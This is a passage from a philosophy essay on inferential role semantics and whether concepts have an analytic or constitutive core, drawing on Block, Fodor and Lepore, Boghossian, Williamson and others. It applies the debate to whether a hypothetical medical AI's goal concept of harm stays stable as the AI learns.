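Block makes this exact with a simple construction. Let the value of a sentence be a pair of sets, one of the inferences that lead to it and one of the inferences that lead from it. Let the value of a word be the set of the values of all the sentences that contain it. We can then find the value of "rattling snakes are dangerous" by searching the value of "snake" for that sentence's pair. This gives a function from the values of words to the values of sentences, which is what compositionality requires in formal semantics.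 The construction also handles probabilities. The role of "this snake is dangerous" is a list of the probabilities the sentence would have given each other sentence, rather than the single figure of 1%. Given "this is rattling", the sentence has a probability of 100% for the first person in the toy example and 0% for the second, so their roles for the parts differ after all.

In their book on holism, Fodor and Lepore reply that this would make "rattling snakes are dangerous" analytic, which they call preposterous. Block answers that holists and their opponents disagree about whether being dangerous is part of what "rattling snake" means, so Fodor and Lepore can't assume that it isn't. They also can't rely on Quine's view that the notion of analyticity is confused, because they have already accepted that the inference from "rattling snake" to "rattling" is analytic, and if the notion were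 confused, they couldn't use it against the holist.

A better objection is that the construction doesn't explain how anyone understands a new phrase. Nobody learns the word "snake" by memorising the inferences for every sentence that contains it. Block grants this, and distinguishes two kinds of compositionality. The semantic kind requires only a function from the meanings of parts to the meanings of wholes. The psychological kind concerns how people represent the meanings of words and combine them. Only the psychological kind would explain how people understand new sentences, and Block thinks a theory of meaning doesn't have to provide it. The semantic kind is enough to answer the charge that holism and compositionality are inconsistent. But Fodor and Lepore called compositionality non-negotiable because of what it explains, and the semantic kind doesn't explain it.

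In *Do inferential roles compose?*, McCullagh tries to meet a stricter requirement, that a finite theory must derive the roles of phrases from the roles of individual words. The theory could contain a rule that allows speakers to replace "brown" with "dangerous", but only where it occurs with "is a cow". Such a rule looks contrived, but McCullagh points out that even the inference from "brown" to "coloured" is limited, since it works for "John's suit is brown" and fails for "nothing in Gerald's room is brown". A finite number of these rules would be enough, because a brain stores only finitely many beliefs and people work out the rest. Speakers whose language has words like "if" and "and" don't need the special rules, because they can believe that if something is brown and is a cow, it is dangerous, and draw the conclusion from that.

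McCullagh admits that the rule could just as well belong to "cow" as to "brown", but thinks this is harmless because speakers would make the same inferences either way. The choice would matter more to anyone trying to find out whether a goal has drifted. Suppose the medical AI learns that harmed children often hide their pain. A theorist could include this in the role of CHILD or of HARM, but only HARM occurs in the AI's goal. If nothing favours one choice over the other, there may be no fact about whether the discovery changed the goal.

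Total roles, then, are compositional, at least in one respectable sense. That helps holists, though they still face content drift. It also helps molecularists, because Block's construction works for any selection of inferences. Whatever a theorist includes in the roles of sentences carries over to the roles of words. A molecularist could put "dangerous if rattling" in the core of SNAKE, leave out most other beliefs about snakes, and still have a compositional theory. So compositionality by itself doesn't require the core to contain only analytic inferences.

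### Whether constitutive inferences must be analytic

Fodor and Lepore therefore need another reason to think that a molecularist depends on the analytic–synthetic distinction. Block traces their view to the plausible-sounding principle that any inference that helps constitute an expression's meaning is analytic. Block and Boghossian reject this principle for different reasons.

Block's reason is that inferential roles are best suited to explaining narrow content, and narrow contents have no truth conditions. Suppose someone on Earth says truly that Feynman was a genius. On Twin Earth, the man called Feynman is a front for a shy genius who tells him what to say, so the speaker's twin says something false with the same words. The two speakers are internally alike, so their thoughts have the same narrow content. Since one thought is true and the other false, the content they share can't be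 either true or false. Block concludes that narrow content can't be analytic, because something that can't be true can't be true by virtue of meaning.

Block gives a counterexample to the possible reply that some narrow contents, such as that of "water is a liquid", are true wherever they occur. He describes a Twin Earth where water is very rare and most of the substances that people call "liquid" are slippery granular solids. Their sentence "water is a liquid" is false, even though it has the same narrow content as ours. The inference from WATER to LIQUID can therefore help to constitute a narrow content and still lead from a truth to a falsehood.

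Boghossian finds the first part of this argument trivial. If we stipulate that narrow contents can't be true, then of course none of them is true by virtue of meaning. Quine denied that meaning alone could ever make a sentence acceptable, and anyone who calls sentences assertible instead of true still has to say whether some are assertible by virtue of meaning alone. Block replies that to assert something is to commit oneself to its truth, so what can't be true can't be assertible either. The example of water gives Block a more substantial reply, since it shows how facts about the world can undermine an assertion that seemed safe. But WATER is a natural kind concept, and Block notes that claims of analyticity are widely thought to be weak for such concepts, so the example is weaker evidence about BACHELOR, and perhaps about HARM.

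Boghossian's own objection to the principle applies to concepts of every kind. A thinker must be ready to make a constitutive inference, and so must regard it as valid, but it doesn't follow that the inference is valid, let alone that its meaning makes it valid. Boghossian (1994), in *Inferential Role Semantics and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, shows that this distinction is easy to miss. If nobody can mean dog by "dog" without holding "all dogs are animals" true, then meaning dog by "dog" guarantees that one holds the sentence true, but not that it is true. A theory of meaning could require people to believe some obvious empirical facts about dogs without making those facts analytic. Boghossian notes that Quine took a similar view of logic. When a foreigner seems to deny an obvious law of logic, we should suspect the translation because the law is so obvious, not because meaning makes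 it true.

This would let an inference belong to the core of HARM even if it sometimes fails. Suppose that a nurse gives a patient the wrong dose a moment before a second nurse would have made the same mistake. The dose harms the patient, who is arguably no worse off than they would otherwise have been. That may show that the inference from harm to being worse off is invalid. It doesn't show that an AI could have the concept of harm without being disposed to make the inference. (Boghossian later developed an account of defective concepts, whose constitutive inferences are bad ones.)

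Molecularists also have reason to want more than the analytic inferences, because there are too few of them to tell some concepts apart. Block lists what people might consider analytic about cats: they are animals, living beings, and grown-up kittens. Dogs are also animals and living beings, and they are grown-up puppies. Only the words "kitten" and "puppy" distinguish CAT from DOG here, and they raise the same problem again. A molecularist who can use other inferences, such as the one from "dog" to "barks", has many more ways to distinguish the two concepts, but also has to justify many more choices about which inferences to include.

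### What Fodor and Lepore take from Quine

Even if the principle were true, it would matter exactly what Quine had shown. Boghossian finds two different accounts of this in Fodor and Lepore's book, and later a third in their reply to critics.

Fodor and Lepore's strongest claim is that there are no analytic inferences. Together with the principle, this would refute molecularism, but Boghossian argues that it would also refute every other theory of meaning. If there are determinate facts about what words mean, then there are facts about whether two expressions mean the same. If "vixen" and "female fox" do, the inference from "this is a vixen" to "this is a female fox" becomes logically valid when we replace one synonym with the other, so it is analytic. One could deny that any two expressions are ever synonymous, but Boghossian finds it hard to see how that could be so. Atomists must also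 accept analytic inferences if words have determinate meanings, and Boghossian quotes an example from Fodor and Lepore themselves. On the psychologist B. F. Skinner's theory, "dog" means dog because a speaker habitually says it when there are dogs around. If a speaker had the same habit with "shmog", then "whatever is a dog is a shmog" would be analytic for that speaker.

The argument needs only a modest kind of analyticity. Boghossian calls a sentence purely analytic if meaning alone makes it true, and impurely analytic if meaning and logic together make it true. The logical positivists needed pure analyticity because they wanted to explain the truth of logic itself in terms of meaning. Boghossian shares Quine's suspicion of the pure notion and defends only the impure one. Boghossian's later *Postscript* draws a related contrast between a metaphysical notion of analyticity, which Quine was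 right to disparage, and an epistemological notion, which helps explain how we can know things a priori.

The argument also leaves open how many analytic inferences there are. Boghossian reports that Putnam thought there were far fewer than philosophers traditionally supposed, and accepts that this may be right. The word "harm", for example, may have no definition even if "vixen" does.

Elsewhere in the book, Fodor and Lepore credit Quine with a weaker result: if there are analytic truths, we don't know them a priori. Boghossian replies that a molecularist can accept this, because an analytic inference need not be knowable a priori. The speaker with two words for dogs might have to study their own habits to find out that "dog" and "shmog" are synonyms. If a priori knowability doesn't mark out the core, molecularists need another criterion. Fodor and Lepore would have to show that there is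 none, and Boghossian sees no argument for this in their book.

In their reply, Fodor and Lepore retreat to the thesis that there are no inferences that a person must accept in order to mean what they do by their words. Boghossian objects that this begs the question, because to believe that inferential roles constitute meaning is to believe that there are such inferences. If Quine had shown that there are none, that alone would have refuted the view, and Fodor and Lepore would not have needed their argument about brown cows and compositionality. The objection seems right, and Quine's arguments don't obviously support the new thesis. The most relevant one is that people could give up any statement. But a molecularist can agree that the AI could stop inferring that harmed patients are worse off, and add that it would then no longer have the concept of harm.

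### Whether a missing criterion shows a missing distinction

The simplest argument against molecularism is that no principled distinction separates the relations that help determine an expression's meaning from those that don't. Yen (2017), in *Non-holistic Meaning Anatomism and the No-Principled-Basis Consideration*, presents this as the short argument for holism with a new second premise, which doesn't mention analyticity.

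Devitt, who gave this argument the name that appears in Yen's title, and several other philosophers reply that it lacks support. Philosophers have found no generally accepted criterion for separating the inferences, but the inferences may still differ in ways philosophers don't yet know how to specify. People could tell gold from other yellow metals, with occasional mistakes, long before anyone had heard of atomic numbers. Yen accepts this reply, and Fodor and Lepore admit that slippery-slope arguments are notorious for leading from true premises to false conclusions.

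Yen still thinks that molecularists need a criterion for which inferences determine meaning. Holists, as Yen understands them, claim that an expression's meaning is determined only by its inferential relations, and that it depends on every one of them. A molecularist has to find an exception to the second claim. One of Devitt's examples seems to provide one: people who stop inferring that bachelors are frustrated don't seem to change what they mean by "bachelor", as they would if they stopped inferring that bachelors are unmarried. Yen answers, as Jackman does, that meaning can depend on an inference without changing every time the inference does. Similarly, it takes 6 newtons to accelerate 2 kilograms at 3 metres per second squared, and also to accelerate 3 kilograms at 2 metres per second squared, but force still depends on mass.

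Yen thinks the molecularist would have to show that the meaning stayed the same when only the inference to "frustrated" changed. This is very hard because changing one inference usually changes others. Even showing this might not be enough, as Jackman's example of the student's grade shows.

The same reasoning applies to the fever case. Even if the AI kept its concept of harm after the discovery, it doesn't follow that the inference from fever to harm was never in the core, because a moderate holist like Jackman can also say that the AI kept its concept. Molecularism and moderate holism differ over later discoveries. If HARM has a core, the AI can give up any number of beliefs outside it and keep its goal, but if HARM has no core, the next discovery might change the goal. The hospital can't tell which of these is true from the goal's survival so far. It needs a reason to think that the inferences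 differ in kind.

Yen asks why, without such a reason, anyone who has given up atomism should not accept holism. This seems to put too much of the burden on molecularists. Holists also claim that the content of HARM depends on the inference from fever to harm, and the mere possibility of such dependence is not evidence for it. Without a criterion, we have no more reason to put every inference in the core than to put a few there.

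Devitt proposes that an inference counts towards meaning only if it helps to determine reference. Yen agrees that this is a principled way to choose which inferences count, but thinks that Devitt gives no good reason to prefer the resulting view to holism. Two of Devitt's arguments assume that people with different beliefs can't share a holistic meaning, which a moderate holist can deny.

The case against molecularism supports only a demand for a criterion of which inferences are constitutive, which is much weaker than a proof that there can't be one, but the demand is still serious. Boghossian, who rejects nearly every step of Fodor and Lepore's argument, concedes that nobody has found a satisfactory way to specify the constitutive inferences, and that there may be none if meaning doesn't depend on inferential role at all. A good criterion would have to pick out the core of HARM without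 relying on an unexplained notion of analyticity or assuming that we can already tell when a concept has changed. It would also have to explain why an AI can keep its concept of harm when it learns that a fever is harmless, but not if it stops caring whether harmed patients are worse off.

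## Criteria based on what a thinker must accept

A criterion for the core of HARM has to pass four tests. It can't rely on meaning, synonymy or analyticity, because it would then be circular in the way Quine described. It has to pick out a small set of inferences, or the medical AI will keep losing its concept as it learns. The set must still be rich enough to distinguish HARM from concepts such as RISK and COST. And it must be possible to work out whether the AI has the concept from full knowledge of its internal states and dispositions, without first settling what its thoughts are about.

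Wayne Wright (2002), in *Fodor's Epistemic Intuitions of Analyticity*, describes a failed attempt by Putnam to find analytic truths among concepts that have only one criterion. Supposedly, the only way to tell whether Smith is a bachelor is to check whether he is an unmarried man, so "bachelors are unmarried men" is analytic. Fodor objects that the number of criteria depends on synonymy, because "unmarried man" and "not married man" give us one criterion if they are synonyms and two if they aren't. Wright also doubts that there is only one way to tell, since a telemarketer with a list of bachelors to call can find Smith's name on it without thinking about unmarried men. Even if the proposal worked, it wouldn't help the hospital, because doctors have many ways of telling whether a patient has come to harm, so HARM would have no core.

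Other philosophers start from what a thinker has to accept in order to have the concept.

### Transitions that need no further reason

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke identifies a concept by its possession condition, which describes what a thinker must do to have it. AND, for example, is the concept C such that anyone who has C finds these inferences compelling:

- from p and q, as separate premises, to "p C q";
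- from "p C q" to p;
- from "p C q" to q.

Peacocke adds that the thinker must find these inferences *primitively* compelling, which means that the thinker doesn't derive them from other beliefs and doesn't need anything else to confirm that they are correct. A nurse who believes that a patient has a fever and that the patient has a rash needs no argument to conclude that the patient has a fever and a rash. The nurse must also find such inferences compelling because of their form, not for a separate reason in each case.

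This condition does well on all four tests. It describes a pattern of inference and identifies AND as whatever concept fits the pattern, so it doesn't assume we already know which of the thinker's concepts is AND. It lists only three forms of inference. It distinguishes AND from OR, because people who have OR don't find it compelling to infer p from "p or q". We could check whether an AI meets it by looking at which inferences the AI makes and what they depend on.

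Outside logic, some of the transitions start from experience. On Peacocke's account, to have the concept RED, a thinker must be disposed to judge that an object is red when it looks red to them in normal conditions. Peacocke describes the look in terms of the visual sensation, so the thinker doesn't need the concept RED to have the experience. The thinker must also be ready to judge that an object they can't see is red if they take it to have whatever property makes visible objects look that way.

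Rives (2005), in *Concepts*, calls this approach "Concept Pragmatism" and distinguishes two versions. The first individuates concepts by what thinkers judge, and the second individuates some concepts by what thinkers know. Peacocke argues that the first leads to the second, but Rives thinks that anyone who uses concepts to explain psychology has reason to keep to the first. The same goes for anyone who wants to predict what an AI will do, since it will act on its judgments about harm whether or not they amount to knowledge.

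No source applies possession conditions to an AI's concept of harm. Doing so would be difficult because an AI could find an inference primitively compelling and later reject it. The medical AI may find it primitively compelling that a harmed patient is worse off than they would otherwise have been. But before its discovery, it may have found the inference from moderate fever to harm just as compelling. If it learned from thousands of records in which doctors treated fevers as harmful, it might have drawn that inference immediately, without deriving it from anything else.

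Peacocke could reply that a possession condition covers only what *everyone* with the concept finds compelling, and that plenty of people have HARM without making this inference. That is surely right about people, but it assumes we already know who has HARM, which the criterion was supposed to determine. The assumption matters little for AND, where hardly anyone disputes the examples, but a holist would immediately dispute the examples for HARM. Rives finds that one of Peacocke's own arguments that appeals to examples faces a Quinean challenge.

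### Implicit definition, "tonk" and "boche"

Boghossian reached a similar view by asking what entitles people to reason at all. In *Blind Reasoning*, Boghossian and Williamson debate an inference that Boghossian makes. If today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall; today is the 20th; so she is playing. This is modus ponens (from p and "if p, then q", infer q). If Boghossian first had to know that modus ponens is valid, he would need to use modus ponens again to apply that knowledge. He would have to reason that if an inference has this form, it is valid, that this one has the form, and that it is therefore valid. So some reasoning must be "blind", or justified without any supporting belief about its validity.

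Boghossian explains this by saying that nobody can have the concept IF without being willing to reason in this way. A thinker can hardly be blamed for an inference if they couldn't have had the thoughts involved without being willing to make it.

The idea behind this is implicit definition, which gives a word its meaning by stipulating that certain sentences containing it are true, or that certain inferences are valid. Quine had pointed out that nobody could define all the logical words by explicit stipulation, because stating the stipulations would require logical words. Boghossian (2003), in *Epistemic Analyticity*, therefore takes the stipulation to be tacit, so that people give "if" its meaning by treating certain inferences as valid. But treating a sentence as true doesn't guarantee that it is true. Boghossian concludes that grasping the rule is itself enough to entitle thinkers to use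 it, without their having to deduce that entitlement from facts about meaning.

Put generally, this would mean that thinkers are entitled to any inference that they must make in order to have some concept. The logician Arthur Prior had already invented a word that makes trouble for this. The rules for "tonk" are:

- from A, infer "A tonk B";
- from "A tonk B", infer B.

The rules for "tonk" let us infer "the patient is asleep tonk the hospital is on fire" from "the patient is asleep", and then infer "the hospital is on fire". Boghossian thinks there is no such concept as tonk, because someone prepared to infer anything from anything would no longer have recognisable beliefs. A molecularist can learn from this that not every list of inferences is the core of a concept.

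"Boche", an old term of abuse for Germans, is harder to dismiss. The philosopher Michael Dummett suggested that people who have this concept infer "x is boche" from "x is German", and "x is cruel" from "x is boche". But having a word can't entitle anyone to conclude that Germans are cruel. Peacocke requires the rules for a genuine concept to preserve truth, and no possible referent of "boche" would make both of these rules do so. "Boche" would therefore express no concept, but Boghossian finds it hard to believe that racists who use such words fail to express complete thoughts.

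The requirement also allows concepts it should exclude. In an example from *Blind Reasoning*, a confused theorist thinks water is made of some further stuff, which is made of H2O. The theorist calls the stuff "aqua" and adopts two rules, from "x is water" to "x is aqua" and from "x is aqua" to "x is H2O". For all we know, both rules preserve truth, but nobody can find out that water is H2O by making up a word.

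Boghossian decides that concepts like these are real but defective. They force anyone who has them to believe a theory, when people ought to be able to understand a theory and doubt it. NEUTRINO works better. Let T(neutrino) be everything that physicists' theory says about neutrinos. We can split it into two claims:

- (S) ∃F T(F): something is as the theory describes.
- (M) ∃F T(F) → T(neutrino): if something is as the theory describes, then neutrinos are.

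Together these imply T(neutrino). A physicist who doubts that there are neutrinos can reject S and accept M, and Boghossian thinks that having the concept requires accepting only M. We can treat "boche" in the same way: if there is a property that all Germans have and that makes everyone who has it cruel, then being boche is that property. Someone can accept this conditional and still deny that any such property exists.

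Boghossian thinks we should use the conditional version of a concept whenever there is one. Basic logical concepts have no conditional version, because we would need concepts like IF and SOMETHING to state the condition. So he thinks people may use modus ponens without first checking that anything corresponds to "if".

Others deny that "boche" has the rules that Dummett gave it. Chalmers, in *Two-Dimensionalism and Inferentialism*, proposes that only the rules for applying a word determine its meaning, and that the rules for drawing conclusions from it must follow from them. "Boche" would then apply to Germans, and the inference to cruelty would be a mistake about Germans. Williamson (2003), in *Inference, Reference and the Semantics of Pejoratives*, separates a word's sense, which affects the truth of what people say with it, from its tone. The abuse in "boche" could then be part of its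 tone.

These cases show why it matters what designers put into the core of a goal concept. If the core included the inference from moderate fever to harm, the AI would have to either ignore good evidence or give up the concept. Boghossian's repair would avoid this. Let T now stand for the three candidates for the core of HARM from the fever case, taken together. The AI would need to accept only that if something satisfies T, harm does. It could then, without losing the concept, question whether anything satisfies T. If it decided that nothing did, it would still have the goal of preventing harm, with the same content, but it would believe that there was no harm to prevent, and the goal might no longer protect any patients.

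### Competent speakers who disagree

Williamson, an Oxford philosopher, argues against Peacocke and Boghossian that someone can understand a word, and so have the concept it expresses, while rejecting the inferences that supposedly define it. His best-known examples are two imaginary native English speakers who reject the sentence "every vixen is a vixen".

Peter thinks that "every F is a G" is true only if there is at least one F, as many logicians once did. He also believes a conspiracy theory that foxes have never existed and all the evidence for them is fake. He therefore thinks that there are no vixens and that "every vixen is a vixen" is false.

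Stephen believes in foxes, but has a theory of vagueness. He thinks that a sentence about a borderline case is neither true nor false and gives it a value of ½, where truth is 1 and falsehood is 0. He takes the value of "if A, then B" to be the larger of B's value and 1 minus A's value. Some remote ancestors of modern foxes were borderline vixens. For one of these animals, "it is a vixen" has a value of ½, so "if it is a vixen, then it is a vixen" does too. "Every vixen is a vixen" is true only if this conditional is true of everything, so Stephen won't assent to it.

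Peter and Stephen learned English in the usual way and adopted their theories as adults. They use "every" and "vixen" much as other people do, and anyone who argues with them takes them to be wrong about foxes or logic rather than about what the words mean. Williamson concludes that they understand "every vixen is a vixen" even though they reject it. If so, they can also understand and reject "every vixen is a female fox", which was supposed to be a standard example of an analytic truth.

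Peter intends to use the ordinary word "every", and he thinks that other people are wrong about what follows from it. If he meant something unusual by it, he and his critics would not be disagreeing. On Williamson's social picture of understanding, a speaker who is eccentric on one point can make up for it by being competent everywhere else, and can share the meaning of a word with people whose theories about it are very different.

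The logician Vann McGee is a real example. Before the American presidential election of 1980, polls put Ronald Reagan, a Republican, far ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter. John Anderson, another Republican, was a distant third. Well-informed people had good reason to believe two things:

- if a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will;
- a Republican will win.

It follows by modus ponens that if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. But they had no good reason to believe this, because Carter was much more likely than Anderson to win if Reagan lost. McGee took the example to show that modus ponens can fail when one conditional contains another. He may be wrong about that, but it would be absurd to suggest that he doesn't understand the word "if".

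A defender of possession conditions could require only that thinkers accept simpler uses of modus ponens, which McGee does. This would handle McGee's case, but another expert might have a theory that casts doubt on those uses too, and would still be able to discuss elections with everyone else.

### Dispositions that theory can override

Boghossian and Williamson continued to argue about this for two decades and collected the exchange in *Debating the A Priori* (2020). In his review of the book, *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori* (2023), Crispin Wright describes how Boghossian came to qualify the link between understanding and assent, so that understanding requires only a disposition to assent. The disposition must be underived, which means that it doesn't come from the thinker's other beliefs, but theoretical or moral considerations can override it. A glass packed in foam is still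 fragile, and Stephen may likewise still be disposed to accept "every vixen is a vixen" even though he always withholds assent because of his theory. Smokrovic defends a similar view, on which normal reasoners have spontaneous and possibly unconscious dispositions to accept the simplest correct inferences.

This is a good answer to Peter and Stephen as they are when they first adopt their theories, but it is less convincing about how they might be twenty years later. In Boghossian and Williamson (2020), *Boghossian on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori Once Again*, Williamson points out that people can lose underived dispositions, and gives the example of novices in mathematics who gradually stop feeling tempted by a certain kind of mistake. A student might at first want to expand (a + b)² as a² + b², and after enough practice no longer feel any pull to do so. Stephen could lose his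 inclination to assent in the same way. It would be odd if he stopped understanding the word "every" when the last trace of that inclination disappeared, although he went on using the word as before.

Båve, in *Semantic Dispositionalism without Exceptions*, would replace dispositions with claims about how a thinker would infer in other circumstances. Wright thinks these qualifications were never needed, because grasping a concept is knowing what counts as using it properly, and a person can know this without even being disposed to use it that way. Many people know how "Boche" is used but would never say it. Speakers are normally expected to follow the shared practice, so they need a reason to opt out, but a moral objection is enough, as is a logical one such as McGee's. Williamson attacks a strict link, on which people understand if and only if they know the relevant analytic truth. *Is Understanding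 Epistemic in Nature?* treats this link as only one version of the idea that understanding consists in such knowledge.

Logic may be an exception. Wright mentions that Boghossian suggested in conversation that basic logical concepts might require a closer link between grasp and practice, though Wright found no discussion of this in the book. *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic* (2024) gives some support to the idea that logic is special, arguing that people have to reason to revise a theory, so not all of basic logic can be open to empirical revision. Even if that is right, the argument doesn't extend to HARM, because an agent can change its mind about most things without using the concept of harm.

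### The medical AI as a dissenting expert

None of these philosophers discusses an AI's goals, but the medical AI could be in Stephen's position. Suppose it considers the case of the two nurses and the wrong dose, and decides that the first nurse harmed the patient without leaving her worse off. It therefore rejects the general claim that anyone who is harmed is worse off than they would otherwise have been, as some philosophers of harm do. It still reports wrong doses, treats the fact that an act would harm someone as a reason against the act, and argues with doctors about which treatments are harmful.

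The AI certainly seems to still have the concept of harm. But if the inference it rejected belonged to the concept's core, the AI has lost that concept, and an argument has changed its goal. A core was supposed to prevent exactly this kind of content drift.

Conditional acceptance doesn't help here. The AI agrees that something satisfies the three candidate claims, namely the property of being left worse off than one would otherwise have been, but it denies that this property is harm. If it also accepted that harm satisfies the claims if anything does, it would have to accept that harmed patients are worse off, which it rejects. So it must reject the conditional too. Boghossian's repair accommodates people who think nothing fits the theory, but not people who think something other than harm fits it.

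A criterion based on overridable dispositions does better. In ordinary cases, the AI might still infer directly from "drug D harmed her" that "she would have been better off without it", and stop only when it notices a backup cause. The hospital could test for this disposition and, if it found it, conclude that the AI had kept its concept and merely become more careful.

But the AI may have the same sort of disposition about fever. After years of inferring harm from moderate fever, it may still start to make that inference and then correct itself because of what it has learned. Both dispositions could be underived, and new evidence or theory could override both. We would need some further reason to include only one of them in the core.

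Retraining could also remove the disposition. Suppose the developers train the AI on its own corrected reasoning until it no longer starts to infer that the harmed are worse off. It might give the same verdict on every case as before, and the only difference would be that it used to start the inference and then suppress it. It seems arbitrary to say that this training changed its goal. But if the goal stayed the same, the disposition was never necessary for having HARM.

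Wright's account avoids the problem because it requires only that a thinker know how to use the concept. An AI that has learned from much human writing could easily know this, and could show it by explaining how doctors use "harm" and constructing new examples. But an AI whose only goal was to protect the hospital's income could do the same, so knowing how people use a word doesn't show that the agent's goal contains the concept the word expresses. The hospital could try to connect the two by having the AI defer to doctors about what "harm" in its goal means, as Burge's patient defers to doctors about "arthritis". The goal's stability would then depend partly on the doctors, and the hospital would have given up on finding something inside the AI that keeps the goal's narrow content fixed.

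Boghossian's most recent view, as Wright reports it, suggests another solution for concepts like HARM. On this view, a thinker fully understands a fundamental normative concept, such as WRONG, by knowing what follows from applying it. Someone who accepts that an act is wrong is obliged to act and think in certain ways, but the concept doesn't settle which acts are wrong. A perfectly consistent Caligula could understand the word as well as anyone and still have monstrous opinions about what it applies to. Boghossian thinks we need a faculty of intuition, as well as an understanding of the concept, to know that torturing the innocent for pleasure is wrong.

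If HARM worked like this, its core might contain only the inference from "this would harm someone" to "there is a reason against it". The AI could then reject the comparison with how patients would otherwise have fared, and change its mind about fever as often as the evidence required, without losing the concept. But it could also become convinced that only unpaid bills harm patients and still count as having the goal that the hospital gave it. Such a core would also fail to distinguish HARM from INJUSTICE, DISHONESTY or any other concept that gives an agent a reason not to do something.

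## Criteria based on explanation, reference and counterfactuals

An AI could reject any of the three candidate inferences for HARM and still seem to have the concept, so a list of inferences it must accept is a poor way to identify the concept's core. A molecularist could look for some other difference between constitutive inferences and the rest, but Fodor and Lepore find it "hard to imagine what this distinguishing feature of inferences could be". Devitt (1995), in *A Case for Semantic Localism*, quotes their joke that it might be an inference's length, or whether someone makes it on a Tuesday. Philosophers have proposed much better candidates, but it is unclear whether any of them gives HARM a small core that stays the same while the AI learns.

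### Inferences that determine reference

Devitt himself proposes that an inference is constitutive only if it helps determine what the concept refers to. Yen explains that Devitt starts from our use of meanings to explain people's behaviour and to treat their thoughts and words as guides to the world. When a nurse says that a patient has a fever, a doctor learns about the patient only if the doctor knows what the nurse's words refer to.

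A criterion based on reference suits goals well. The hospital approved the goal of preventing harm because of the outcomes that would satisfy it, and those outcomes depend on what HARM applies to. If an inference doesn't affect what HARM applies to, the AI can give up that inference and still aim at the same outcomes.

The inferences that Devitt's rule selects for HARM depend on how HARM gets its reference. If a causal relation to harms alone determines its reference, no inference is constitutive and the atomist is right. If HARM refers to whatever fits the three candidates, those three are the core. If it refers to whatever makes the most of the AI's entrenched beliefs true, every belief about harm helps to determine the reference, and the rule leads back to holism. Devitt has replaced a question about meaning with one about reference. This is some progress, because nobody needs the notion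 of analyticity to study reference, but it still doesn't give the hospital its list of core inferences.

There may also be no single list of beliefs that determines what a term refers to. Brigandt (2004), in *Holism, Concept Individuation, and Conceptual Change*, borrows an example from Philip Kitcher about the chemist Joseph Priestley, who believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. There is no such substance, so Priestley's term "dephlogisticated air" often referred to nothing. But when he described breathing dephlogisticated air, he was referring to oxygen, because that was what he had breathed. Brigandt concludes that no clearly limited set of conditions fixes the reference of such a term. Many beliefs can influence it, and different ones matter on different occasions.

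The medical AI could be in a similar position. When it reads an incident report, its concept HARM might refer to whatever injury the nurse saw, but when it plans a treatment, HARM might refer to whatever fits a description. Devitt could answer that a concept may have two or three fixed ways of referring, and Brigandt admits that the argument is only a sketch. Still, the argument shows that under a reference rule, the core of the AI's concept could change from one task to the next.

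The philosopher Georges Rey objects instead that reference leaves out too much. *Analytic, A Priori, False-And Maybe Non-Conceptual* (Rey 2014) gives examples that include concepts that refer to nothing, such as GHOST, and concepts that depend on people's responses, such as FUNNY and IMMORAL. Two people can laugh at quite different things and still mean the same by "funny". If HARM is at all like these concepts, its content must depend on something in how the AI thinks about harm, as well as on whatever the concept picks out.

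### Inferences that explain the others

In *Explaining Intentionality*, Horwich (2008) looks for what constitutes a word's meaning in the way scientists look for the nature of a substance. Being made of H2O explains water's characteristic symptoms, such as boiling at 100 °C. The symptoms of a word's meaning are the ways people use the word, so the property that constitutes its meaning should be the one that does most to explain all those uses. Horwich thinks this property is a basic propensity, a law-like tendency to accept certain sentences containing the word in certain conditions.

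Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of Horwich's *Reflections on Meaning* says that the basic regularity for "bachelor" is that we accept "the bachelors are the unmarried men". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "red" as another example. People call things red when they look red in good light, and this explains why they call blood and stop signs red, but the explanation doesn't work in the other direction.

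Horwich's rule still concerns the sentences people accept, but a sentence counts toward a word's meaning because accepting it explains other uses of the word, not because understanding the word requires accepting it. We can look for that explanation before we know what the word means, so the rule avoids Quine's circle.

Katzav (2004), in *Horwich on meaning and use*, objects that a disposition to accept sentences would not explain how people use words. If so, this criterion would be undermined, since it relies on explanation. But the objection seems less serious when one disposition explains another. An AI's tendency to count people as harmed when something leaves them worse off may well explain why it thinks drug D harms people with kidney disease, even if nothing in its use of the word "harm" explains that tendency.

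A criterion based on explanation alone would also count too much of a word's history as part of its meaning. The word "lobbying" comes from the lobbies of buildings where politicians used to meet, and we call the hole in a needle an eye because of its shape. The older uses explain the newer ones, but they are no longer part of what the newer ones mean. To fix this, Rey asks what a use depends on now. If people stopped using "eye" for the eyes of animals, they would still talk about the eye of a needle, but they would no longer call part of a drawing an eye. The core use is the one that the others depend on, both for their explanation and for their continued use, and that doesn't depend on them.

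This matters for a trained system because almost everything the medical AI does with HARM, including its mistakes, has some explanation in its training data. On Rey's version, an inference belongs to the core only if other inferences depend on it today, so coming first in training is not enough.

### Removing inferences one at a time

Neither Horwich nor Rey turns this into a procedure, but we can construct one for a small stipulated case. Suppose that the medical AI makes six inferences with HARM:

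- comparison: from "this left the patient worse off than they would otherwise have been" to "this harmed the patient", and back;
- welfare: from "this harmed someone" to "they can fare well or badly";
- reason: from "this would harm someone" to "there is a reason against it";
- drug: from "this patient has kidney disease and takes drug D" to "drug D is harming this patient";
- fever: from "this patient has a moderate fever" to "the fever is harming this patient";
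- treatment: from "this patient has a moderate fever" to "there is a reason against leaving the fever alone".

We remove one of the six inferences, leave the AI's other beliefs alone, and see which of the remaining five the AI stops making. Then we put the inference back and repeat the test with each of the others. An inference belongs to the core if removing it makes the AI stop making at least one other inference, and if the AI still makes it whichever one of the others we remove.

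The result depends on how the AI acquired its inferences. Suppose the first AI believed that fevers slow recovery, and concluded that they leave patients worse off and so harm them. The second AI learned to connect fever with harm directly, from thousands of records in which doctors treated fevers as harmful. The two AIs are otherwise alike.

| Inference removed | What the first AI stops inferring | What the second AI stops inferring |
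|---|---|---|
| comparison | welfare, drug, fever, treatment | welfare, drug |
| welfare | nothing | nothing |
| reason | treatment | treatment |
| drug | nothing | nothing |
| fever | treatment | treatment |
| treatment | nothing | nothing |

The core of the first AI's concept consists of two inferences, comparison and reason. The inference about fever supports the one about treatment, but it is not basic because it depends on comparison. Welfare, one of the three original candidates, is also outside the core, because the AI makes that inference only because nothing can be worse off unless it can fare well or badly. When this AI discovers that moderate fevers often help patients, it gives up two inferences outside the core and keeps its goal, as the molecularist hoped.

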